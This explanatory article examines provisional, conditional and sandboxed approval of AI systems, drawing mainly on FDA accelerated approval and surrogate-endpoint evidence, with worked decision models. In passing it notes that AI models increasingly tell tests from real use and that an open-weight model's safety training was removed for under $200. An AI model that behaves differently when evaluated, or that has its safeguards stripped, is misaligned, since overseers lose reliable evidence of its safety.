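# Graduated, provisional and sandboxed approval of AI systems

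## What lies between approval and prohibition

Graduated, provisional and sandboxed approval let a regulator permit a product before the usual evidence is complete, and limit the permission while more evidence comes in. Regulators use them for drugs, nuclear reactors, drones and financial services, and governments and developers are now trying or proposing them for AI. On December 3, 2026, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tirabrutinib, a pill for a rare lymphoma that begins in the brain or spinal cord. The evidence of efficacy came from a trial of 47 patients who all took the drug, with no comparison group (FDA, 2026). Tumors shrank or disappeared in 68% of the patients (Feldman, 2026). The manufacturer may now sell the drug, although nobody has yet confirmed its benefit, and continued approval may depend on studies that do.

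### Approval, prohibition and affirmative safety

Regulators ordinarily license dangerous products through premarket approval. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes regulating AI much as governments regulate aircraft, calls this "approval regulation." A firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator expressly agrees. The regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate safety, and drug makers must also show that their products work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a license that covers development, production and marketing. Regulators can also approve such steps separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves the design of an aircraft in one decision and the manufacture of copies in another.

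Premarket approval starts by forbidding every new product, so at first it has the same effect as a prohibition. The difference is that a firm refused approval can apply again with better experiments, while under a prohibition lawmakers have ruled out the product, or a use of it, whatever the experiments show.

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that the developer of a high-risk AI system should make a positive case that its activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. A regulator would first list categories of risk and set a threshold for each. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The developer would then assemble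 evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about its own practices, such as how well it protects the model from theft. Where the burden is not on the developer, a product can stay on sale until a regulator, a court or an injured user shows that it is dangerous.

### Why a single yes or no is awkward

Some of the evidence regulators want does not exist until people use the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in AI, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark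 scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose system, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

If a regulator can only approve or prohibit an AI system, approval exposes everyone to whatever the tests missed, while prohibition protects them but also prevents the use that would have supplied the missing evidence. The regulator may therefore know no more a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the wider problem that policymakers risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

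However, use provides only weak evidence about rare disasters. Wasil and colleagues note that nuclear regulators expect evidence that a reactor design will suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. To show this with 95% confidence just by running reactors, operators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of seeing no core damage in T reactor-years is about e^(−T/10,000), which drops to 5% when T reaches roughly 30,000. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design instead. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He warned against treating a fault as safe because it had not yet caused a catastrophe, unless engineers completely understood it. A limited release can reveal how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but an uneventful trial provides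 almost no evidence about a catastrophe with odds of 1 in 100,000, so the assurance has to come from elsewhere.

### The four working parts

A regulator that grants any intermediate permission has to decide what evidence to require before people can use the product, how widely it may be used, what the developer must do while it is in use, and how the permission ends.

Intermediate approval usually requires weaker evidence than full approval, and the evidence can be weak in several ways at once. The tirabrutinib trial was small, had no comparison group, and relied on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumor shrinkage in place of survival. A larger trial would have fixed only the first of these weaknesses.

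An exposure cap limits the users, power, area, time or uses while evidence is still coming in. The lymphoma drug tirabrutinib, for example, is only for adults who have already had at least one treatment, including one based on high-dose methotrexate. For AI, the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) require a plan for testing in real-world conditions to describe the test's geographical, population and temporal scope. A cap reduces the damage if the early judgment was wrong, but it also limits what anyone can learn. If a product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a release to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of showing no such harm, and a regulator who then lifts the cap has learned very little about that risk.

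Post-market obligations are the studies, reports or safeguards that a developer must supply once its product is in use. Some are meant to answer a question that the regulator has set in advance. For example, the FDA (2026) gave early approval to camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, in September 2026. It had not established whether patients benefit from switching treatment when a blood test first finds a resistance mutation, before the disease visibly worsens, so it required confirmatory studies. Other obligations are meant to detect problems that nobody has predicted. Under the AI Act, "post-market monitoring" means that a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its systems to identify any need for correction.

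The exit can be full approval, expiry or withdrawal. An exit criterion is the result that a developer must show before a system moves to the next stage, and setting it in advance lets both sides know what would count as success. Expiry and withdrawal both end the permission, but they differ in who has to act. A permission with an end date lapses unless the developer returns with evidence, whereas one without an end date continues until the regulator assembles a case and acts, so the product stays permitted during any delay. EU law also distinguishes withdrawal, which stops an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which takes back or disables systems that organizations already have. From here on, "withdrawal" covers both.

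*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026), summarizes a similar scheme by Claudio Novelli and colleagues that divides the sandbox process into three phases. Designers decide on eligibility before testing, realism and oversight during it, and the exit pathway after it. Exposure and duties both fall in the middle phase, but it helps to treat them separately because a regulator can tighten one while relaxing the other.

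### The forms of permission

Provisional approval is a general term for permission granted before the usual evidence is complete, on terms that can end it. It is called conditional when the regulator attaches a specific duty. Conditional approval requires less evidence at the start and makes supplying the rest one of the duties. It doesn't have to limit how many people use the product. For example, a drug approved early can be available to any patient in the approved group whose doctor prescribes it.

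Limited-access release limits exposure by offering a model only to selected users. In AI, the developer often makes this decision alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes it among deployment decisions, which determine whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) likewise describe structured access (offering a model through an interface the developer controls) and staged release (widening access step by step) as choices a developer makes about its own product. Unless a law or regulator sets the limit on access, the developer can lift it at any time.

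A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited program in which firms develop or test products under a regulator's close supervision. Some programs also relax rules for participants, but not all do. Under the AI Act, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The work may include tests on real people in real settings. Such testing does not count as placing the system on the market if the tester meets the Act's conditions.

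A waiver lets a named operator depart from a general rule on stated conditions. For example, the US regulation for small drones, eCFR's *§ 107.200 Waiver policy and requirements*, still requires an applicant to describe the proposed operation completely and justify the claim that it can be safe under the waiver's terms. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration may waive only rules on a specified list, and may add further limits.

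Staged authorization is a sequence of permissions. An authority must approve each expansion of a system's use, and the system must meet the criteria for completing one stage before it can enter the next. Under Salvador's proposal, for instance, a developer would need authorization before training a large model, and a further finding that the model meets agreed requirements before deploying it. Staged release can follow the same steps, but nobody outside the company has the power to refuse one.

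| Form | What it mainly changes | Who usually decides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Less evidence to enter, with the remainder owed later | Regulator | Full approval or withdrawal |
| Limited-access release | Exposure, through a choice of users | Developer | Wider release or closure of access |
| Regulatory sandbox | Closer supervision for a fixed time | Regulator, once a firm applies | Expiry, then the ordinary rules |
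| Waiver | A general rule, for one operator | Regulator | Expiry or withdrawal |
| Staged authorization | Each exit, which becomes the next entry test | Regulator, at every stage | Final approval, a halt or withdrawal |

Actual programs mix these forms. A sandbox may include waivers, and the first stage of a staged authorization may be a limited-access release. The name of a form doesn't show whether the developer still has to prove safety, because a regulator can require strong evidence for a small trial or only weak evidence for a national launch.

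### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Software engineers use "sandbox" differently, to mean an isolated computing environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sandboxing in this sense as a safeguard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. An operator might stop an agent from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files, which makes the agent easier to oversee. The method does not suit work that requires the agent to act directly in the world.

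Either kind of sandbox can exist without the other. A company can isolate a model on its own servers with no regulator involved, and a firm in a regulatory program can test its product on members of the public with no technical isolation. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the regulatory program.

### Frontier models, hosted and open

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A model falls behind the frontier when stronger ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. General-purpose means that one model can do many distinct tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, and that other firms can build it into their own products. This complicates every cap on uses. A drug regulator can approve a pill for one disease in one group of patients, but a frontier model comes with no comparable list of uses.

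How much control a developer keeps after releasing a model depends on where the model runs. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, limit how much each person uses, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or retire the model, as Toh and Jain point out. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer has none of those controls over the downloaded copies.

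Some developers take intermediate approaches, such as letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for their own purposes) or attaching license restrictions to weights that they publish. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can retrieve all the copies of a published model, although websites can hinder casual misuse by taking it down. The original safety tests also don't cover versions that others modify. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

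Openness has substantial benefits. People can run the model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, and look for flaws that the developer missed. The search for flaws produces evidence from use, though no one is obliged to send it to the developer or a regulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. For a stronger open-weight model, the release decision has to rest almost entirely on evidence gathered beforehand, because a later exposure cap or withdrawal cannot reach the copies. Hosting a model does not fully prevent copies from escaping the developer's control, because the weights can be stolen. They amount to a single computer file, and Salvador observes that a thief who obtains it is in much the same position as if they had trained the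 model themselves.

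## When it pays to approve before the evidence is complete

Approving a product early for limited use may show whether it is safe, but it puts the first users at some risk. A small model can show when that risk is worth taking.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide on a system that people could use for N periods. With probability p the system is unsafe. Each period of full use brings a benefit b if it is safe and a harm h if it is not. Refusal is worth 0. Full approval is worth

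N[(1 − p)b − ph].

The regulator can also approve provisionally. A trial then runs for T periods at a share x of full use. If the system is unsafe, the trial reveals this with probability d, and the regulator then succeeds in withdrawing it with probability w. Otherwise the system goes into full use for the remaining N − T periods. Provisional approval is worth

xT[(1 − p)b − ph] + (N − T)[(1 − p)b − p(1 − dw)h].

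The part before the plus sign is the expected result of the trial itself. In the part after it, 1 − dw is the chance that an unsafe system stays in use because the trial missed the danger or the regulator could not act on it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system is unsafe | 0.2 |
| b | Benefit per period of full use, if safe | 1 |
| h | Harm per period of full use, if unsafe | 6 |
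| N | Total periods | 10 |
| T | Periods of trial | 2 |
| x | Share of full use during the trial | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the trial reveals an unsafe system | 0.8 |
| w | Chance that withdrawal then succeeds | 0.9 |

With these illustrative values, a period of full use loses 0.4 on average, so full approval is worth −4.0. The trial loses 0.08 and each of the eight periods after it gains 0.464, so provisional approval is worth about +3.6. A regulator that could only fully approve or refuse would refuse and miss this gain.

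The gain depends heavily on withdrawal. Provisional approval is better than refusal only if w is above about 0.43. At w = 0.2 it is worth about −1.7, and for an open-weight model w is close to zero. Better monitoring cannot make up for a very weak power to withdraw, because d and w enter the formula only as a product. At w = 0.2, provisional approval would be worse than refusal even if the trial caught every unsafe system.

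The best choice also depends on the initial odds. With the other values in the table, provisional approval is the best of the three choices when p is between about 4% and 36%. For safer systems, the benefits lost to the cap outweigh the harm it prevents, and for more dangerous ones, refusal is better. At w = 0.2, the range narrows to about 9% to 16%.

The calculation so far assumes that an unsafe system goes into full use if withdrawal fails. Under staged authorization, use is capped at a tenth of full use until the regulator lifts the cap, so a system that the regulator knows to be unsafe but cannot remove would stay at that level. With w still at 0.2, this change alone raises the value from −1.7 to about +3.8.

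The model also favors provisional approval because it leaves out the chance that the regulator withdraws a safe system by mistake. If that happened to 10% of safe systems, the original +3.6 would drop to about +3.0.

### Waiting, piloting and learning from use

Economists use the term "option value" for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, compares deploying now, waiting and running a pilot. A company that waits commits no money but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organization. A pilot lets the company learn this at a limited cost and leaves the larger decision open. A regulator faces much the same choice, except that the public bears any losses from its pilots.

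Waiting is better if a laboratory can supply the same evidence. In the worked example, two periods of laboratory tests that caught 80% of unsafe systems would be worth about +4.5, because nobody would be exposed and the regulator would have nothing to withdraw. The trial is better only if the laboratory would catch fewer than about 71%. The case for early approval therefore depends on evidence that only use can provide. Economists have modeled AI regulation with opposite assumptions about whether such evidence exists.

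*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. The best policy is to start where the damage would be smallest and add sectors as confidence grows, usually slowly at first and faster later. In the paper's illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8%, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption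 takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster improvement delays adoption in this way when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there.

In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule barring adoption in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would be better than leaving companies free to choose. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it involves no supervised testing. The sectors "inside" the sandbox are the ones that may adopt when they like.

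In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by contrast, harm comes to light only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the level of use as a share of full use. If adoption is reversible, the best choice is either full use or none. With the payoffs from the worked example, two periods and no discounting, full use loses 0.4 on average in the first period but reveals for certain whether the system is harmful. The 80% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period more than makes up for that loss. A trial at a tenth of full use would be pointless, because finding no harm would lower the chance of danger only from 20% to about 18%, and going ahead makes sense only below about 14%. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a partial start can be best, because it limits how much adoption society can't undo.

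Gans's model fits very rare harms fairly well, because the chance of seeing one rises roughly in proportion to the number of users. The worked example assumes a trial that catches 80% of unsafe systems at a tenth of full use, which is plausible only for harms that are fairly common or that testers know how to look for.

Even when use produces evidence, a regulator may do better not to act on it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities such as mergers, where information arrives only once the activity is under way and undoing it is costly. The paper works out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision.

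### How developers respond

In the worked example, the regulator sees all the trial's results. In practice, the developer often pays for the evidence and sees it first, so the approval rules also affect how much evidence there is.

In Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani's *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018), the evidence is public, but the firm decides how long to test. An ideal planner would abandon the product if test results lowered confidence in it to a low threshold, and launch it if they raised confidence to a high one. After launch, the planner would withdraw the product if confidence dropped to a level between the two. The firm earns the same whether or not the product is harmful, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. A credible threat of withdrawal gives the firm reason to gather some evidence before launch when confidence is near the withdrawal threshold,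 however expensive the testing.

How strict the regulator should be depends on how much a good product would benefit people other than the firm. Where that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues would keep approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds and make the firm liable for harm, to discourage it from testing doubtful products for too long. Where the benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the firm would give up testing too early, so the regulator should relax both thresholds and remove liability. This is a serious argument for lenient approval, but withdrawal in the model is free and immediate. In practice, as Henry and colleagues observe, weak surveillance keeps the FDA from withdrawing drugs in time.

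A regulator that can act only after launch has a harder problem. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating its harms. The regulator can fine the firm or ban the product once someone has proved harm. Without proof, a ban succeeds only with some probability, which represents political and legal obstacles, much as w does above. They find that if the rules lead the regulator to decide efficiently, the firm has no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the product stays on the market while its harm is unknown, and discovering the harm only brings a fine. If the expected harm is large, disclosure could save the product from a ban, but the fines would take all the profit. To get the firm to investigate at all, lawmakers have to accept some inefficient decisions,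 such as bans without proof where the expected harm is small. The regulator in this model lacks the power to demand tests before launch, which affirmative safety relies on.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that the firm learns in private while it develops a technology that nobody can later undo. Because the regulator doesn't know what the firm might discover, or how fast, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. That rule charges the firm a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further charge as development proceeds, and limits how far development can go. Below the limit, nothing distorts the firm's response to bad news. Since the firm always wants to go further than the regulator does, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the firm does.

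The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Rare and extreme harms make this likely, because every month without a disaster is reassuring. With no hard limit, worst-case losses can grow without bound. The regulator may move the limit as it learns, but only based on its own beliefs. A developer's assurance that a trial is going well is therefore no reason to raise an exposure cap, and a regulator without its own expertise has no sound basis for raising one.

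Regulators also have distorted incentives. In Malladi's *Judged in Hindsight* (2020), a regulator that will be judged in hindsight limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information. A regulator's delay is therefore weak evidence that waiting has option value.

### Adaptive licensing

The best-developed practical version of these ideas comes from medicine. In *Adaptive licensing*, Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012) proposed repeated rounds of gathering data on a drug and revising its license. They objected that conventional licensing presumes an experimental drug is fully vetted from the moment of approval. They reviewed eight existing proposals, including one from Health Canada. *Gradual versus binary drug licensing process* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2012) reports their conclusion that a successful program would need to acknowledge how much uncertainty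 is acceptable, control prescribing more tightly and collect more data on drugs in use.

Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, describe an approach in which a drug first reaches a defined group of patients, often based on smaller studies, and regulators then widen or narrow that group under a plan agreed beforehand. They also argue that early access matters for slow diseases as well as for those that kill quickly, where people usually think it matters most. For any disease with a steady number of new cases, each year of delay means that one more annual cohort passes the point where treatment could help, whether the disease takes months or decades.

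Eichler and colleagues hold that a drug's expected benefits must outweigh its expected risks for the patients who receive it, and that only the certainty of the estimate may be lower. The worked example justifies a trial that fails this test, because the trial's users lose 0.08 on average so that later users can gain. A regulator following this rule would have to refuse the trial or find a group of users for whom the expected benefits already outweighed the expected risks.

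Eichler and colleagues expected adaptive licensing to expose patients to less risk overall than the existing system, despite the smaller amount of early data. This prediction depended on close monitoring and the political will to restrict or withdraw drugs that performed worse than expected. Some bodies that assess the value of treatments considered adaptive licensing an unjustified departure from proven routes to market, and those who pay for drugs were wary of expensive products with little evidence. The European Medicines Agency adopted a much weaker form of the idea, called "adaptive pathways." Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues (2019), in *The Iterative Development of Medicines Through the European Medicine Agency's Adaptive Pathway*, describe it as an opportunity for early discussion among companies, regulators and others rather than a new licensing tool.

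### Harm that does not grow with the number of users

The worked example assumes that limiting a system to a tenth of its full use also cuts the harm to a tenth. Suppose that an unsafe system also has a 5% chance of triggering an irreversible loss L during the trial, however few people use it, since one malicious user or one stolen copy might be enough. With a 20% chance that the system is unsafe, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × L, or 0.01L. This outweighs the gain of 3.6 once L exceeds about 360, roughly 60 times the harm from one period of full use of an unsafe system.

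A smaller trial barely helps. Cutting the number of users almost to zero would raise the threshold only from 363 to about 371, even if the trial somehow remained as informative. Perfect withdrawal would raise it only to 440, since withdrawal cannot reverse a loss that has already happened. But reducing the 5% chance to 0.5% would raise it to about 3,600. For this kind of harm, the regulator gains far more from safeguards and evidence in place before the trial than from limits on the trial itself.

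Several of the formal models rest on assumptions that fail if a single user can cause a loss that falls on everyone. Gans assumes that damage is proportional to adoption, so starting small always limits the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman add up damage over the sectors that use the technology, so keeping it out of the dangerous sectors protects them. Henry and colleagues assume that harm builds up only while a product is on the market. The possibility of such a loss also makes it more important to settle whether society can learn by waiting. If it can, the case for delay is stronger, but if it can learn only from use, it has to risk the loss to find out.

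The hard limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose holds up better than an exposure cap because it need not be a limit on users. One of their examples is a limit on the size of frontier models, measured by the computation used to train them. Such a limit could prevent a dangerous capability from being developed, whereas an exposure cap only restricts who can use it. The regulator would still have to set the initial limit based on what it believed before development began.

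## Approving drugs on early evidence

The FDA has approved drugs on incomplete evidence since 1992, through a process called accelerated approval. That is long enough for researchers to count how often the early judgments were right. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), and most of the recent ones have been for cancer drugs.

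### The 1992 rule

The pathway came out of the AIDS crisis. US law required rigorous trials of effectiveness, and people with a fatal disease had to wait for drugs while companies ran those trials. Patient advocates pressed for earlier access. The FDA had already approved two AIDS drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), the agency explained that it had been able to approve them without such a rule because studies of whether patients benefited were nearly complete and the manufacturers had agreed beforehand to withdraw the drugs quickly if they failed. The new rule made safeguards of this kind a general requirement.

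Congress wrote the pathway into law in 1997, and FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes its current form. A drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. It must also affect a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, meaning an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive. An early clinical effect, such as one that doctors can measure before death or irreversible damage, can replace the surrogate if it is reasonably likely to predict the later outcome.

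This standard relaxes only the evidence required to link the surrogate to patient benefit. The manufacturer must still prove, in adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug changes the surrogate. The conclusion that this change will benefit patients may rest on judgment at first, but the manufacturer must later support it with a confirmatory trial. The FDA also accepts surrogates for ordinary approval, but only those already known to predict benefit, such as blood pressure.

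Leber, the FDA division head responsible for reviewing Alzheimer's drugs, objected to the proposal, arguing that early access to "promising" drugs is different from early access to safe and effective ones, as Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act* reported. Another objection was that the rule let belief replace evidence. The FDA replied that it was applying the same legal standard to a different type of data, and that a surrogate would need support from epidemiology, biology or earlier treatments.

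The FDA has to judge how much evidence is enough, and it has sometimes been lenient. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that patients in the trials reached less than 1%.

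### Safety evidence and the European version

Accelerated approval still requires proof of safety. The expected benefit must outweigh the known risks, as in Eichler and colleagues' version of adaptive licensing. The uncertainty the FDA accepts is mainly about whether the benefit is real. But the FDA acknowledges that it may also know less about rare or delayed harms, because the trials are often smaller or shorter than usual.

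Such harms do turn up after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, typically about two years after approval. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of ordinarily approved cancer drugs, so it cannot show how much accelerated approval contributed to these safety problems.

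The 1992 rule lets the FDA restrict a drug to certain hospitals or specially trained doctors if it would otherwise be unsafe, but the agency expected to do this rarely. Without such a restriction, there is no limit on how many patients can receive the drug, and doctors seem to treat accelerated approval as if it were full approval. In a study of 29 cancer uses, prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by 1 point after full approval (described in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*).

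The European Union's counterpart, conditional marketing authorization, has broader eligibility criteria. Regulators may accept less comprehensive clinical data than usual for a serious condition with high unmet need, provided that the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk of getting the remaining data later. The manufacturer takes on specific obligations, and regulators reassess the authorization every year, whereas a US accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the manufacturer ends it.

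Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, examined all 26 cancer medicines given conditional approval in Europe in those six years. All 28 main studies supporting the approvals used surrogate endpoints, and 26 of the studies had no comparison group. The median study measured efficacy in about 100 patients.

### How a surrogate misleads

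The FDA gave the best-known warning in the 1992 rule itself. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

The FDA described two ways this can happen. The surrogate may not cause the outcome, however plausible the link. Or the drug may do less good and more harm than expected, which only large, long trials would reveal. Bevacizumab (Avastin) is an example of the second. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it lengthened progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer grows. The drug did not lengthen life, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues connect to deaths caused by the treatment. Tumor measurements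 cannot detect that kind of harm. A surrogate chosen to predict a drug's benefit usually carries no information about its toxicity, so even an accurate one can make the drug look better than it is.

### What validation takes

Showing that patients who do well on a surrogate live longer is not enough to validate it, because the surrogate can predict survival even when the drug doesn't extend it. Suppose half the patients in a trial are robust and will live 24 months, and half are frail and will live 8 months. A drug shrinks tumors in 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones, but changes nobody's survival. The patients whose tumors shrank will live 20.8 months on average and the others 11.2, so tumor shrinkage predicts survival very well even though the drug has no effect on it. A trial with no comparison group would show only the 9.6-month gap. A randomized trial would show that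 treated and untreated patients both live 16 months on average.

A validated surrogate has to predict what happens to the outcome when treatment changes the surrogate. Researchers can test this across many randomized trials. For each trial i they calculate the drug's effect on the surrogate, aᵢ, and its effect on survival, bᵢ, both relative to the comparison group. They then fit a line:

bᵢ = α + βaᵢ.

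The surrogate is useful if treatments with larger effects on it tend to have larger effects on survival (β is clearly positive), if no effect on it means roughly no effect on survival (α is near zero), and if the trials lie close to the line. Closeness is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. A single trial, however large, provides only one point. A relationship found in one disease or type of drug may not hold in another.

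Validating a surrogate is slow because it requires a set of finished trials that measured survival, and the surrogate was meant to save the time such trials take. For cancer drugs, the links between survival and common surrogates such as tumor response and progression-free survival are weak to moderate, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). Outside cancer, Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues looked for published meta-analyses, which pool results from several studies, on 37 surrogates that the FDA has used. Most of the surrogates lacked strong support. FDA officials answered that the agency also relies on other evidence, including its own internal analyses. Ross told Precision Medicine Online that the agency should then publish those analyses. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which surrogates are well supported.

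The evidence is unsettled on whether clearing amyloid plaque from the brain is a good surrogate for slowing Alzheimer's disease. Ross's group found three meta-analyses, and their results conflicted. In 2021 the FDA used this surrogate to approve aducanumab, after its advisers had voted against ordinary approval. Three of the advisers then resigned. In 2023 the FDA approved lecanemab on the same surrogate, and later that year gave it full approval on evidence that it slowed cognitive decline modestly, by about 27%.

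### How often early approvals proved right

Whether an early approval was right depends on the standard used. An approval "converts" to full approval when the FDA considers the manufacturer's duty fulfilled, which is a weaker result than evidence that patients live longer or better.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to track 46 cancer indications (a drug paired with a use) that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Of these, 29 had converted to full approval, but only 20 had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine gained full approval without such a result. Another 19 had shown no improvement, and seven had no results yet. About half of the indications with results had therefore shown a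 benefit.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found a similar conversion rate.

| Cohort | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 US cancer indications, 2013–2017 (Liu and colleagues) | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% of all 46 improved survival or quality of life |
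| 166 US cancer indications, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 61% | 18% | 20% | 33% of the 102 converted improved survival |
| 26 EU cancer medicines, 2017–2022 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | 38% | 8% | 54% | 17% of the 18 rated had substantial benefit, judged on the early trials |

The last column uses a different test in each row, so its percentages are not comparable. The European figure may be low because it is based on ratings of the limited evidence available at approval.

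Conversion to full approval is often based on another surrogate measure. Liu and colleagues found that, of 48 indications converted between 2013 and 2023, 19 were converted based on survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumor response. One was converted even though its confirmatory trial was negative. For 30 of the 48, the fully approved use differed from the original one, often because the company had tested the drug at an earlier stage of treatment. It could then remain unknown whether the drug helped the patients for whom it was first approved.

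A drug may work even if its trial doesn't show longer survival. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which shrinks any difference between the groups, and some trials are too small to detect a difference. Cliff, who co-wrote the study, said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that survival should carry most weight in rapidly fatal cancers, while good data on quality of life matter more in slower ones. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined reported quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. On a European scale that combines outcomes, side effects and quality of life, 46 of the 98 trials they could rate showed high benefit, a better record than survival alone suggests.

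A stricter test for early approval would help somewhat. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 US indications that the FDA had approved on trials without a comparison group and that later left the market. In the median trial, tumors responded in 24% of patients, compared with 38% for the indications in Tibau and colleagues' study that converted to regular approval. But the two ranges overlap heavily, so a minimum response rate would also keep out some drugs that work.

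### Earlier access and its price

Early approval brings important drugs to market about three years sooner. When a drug works, this greatly benefits patients who would have died before ordinary approval. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukemia, was approved this way, as were early HIV drugs.

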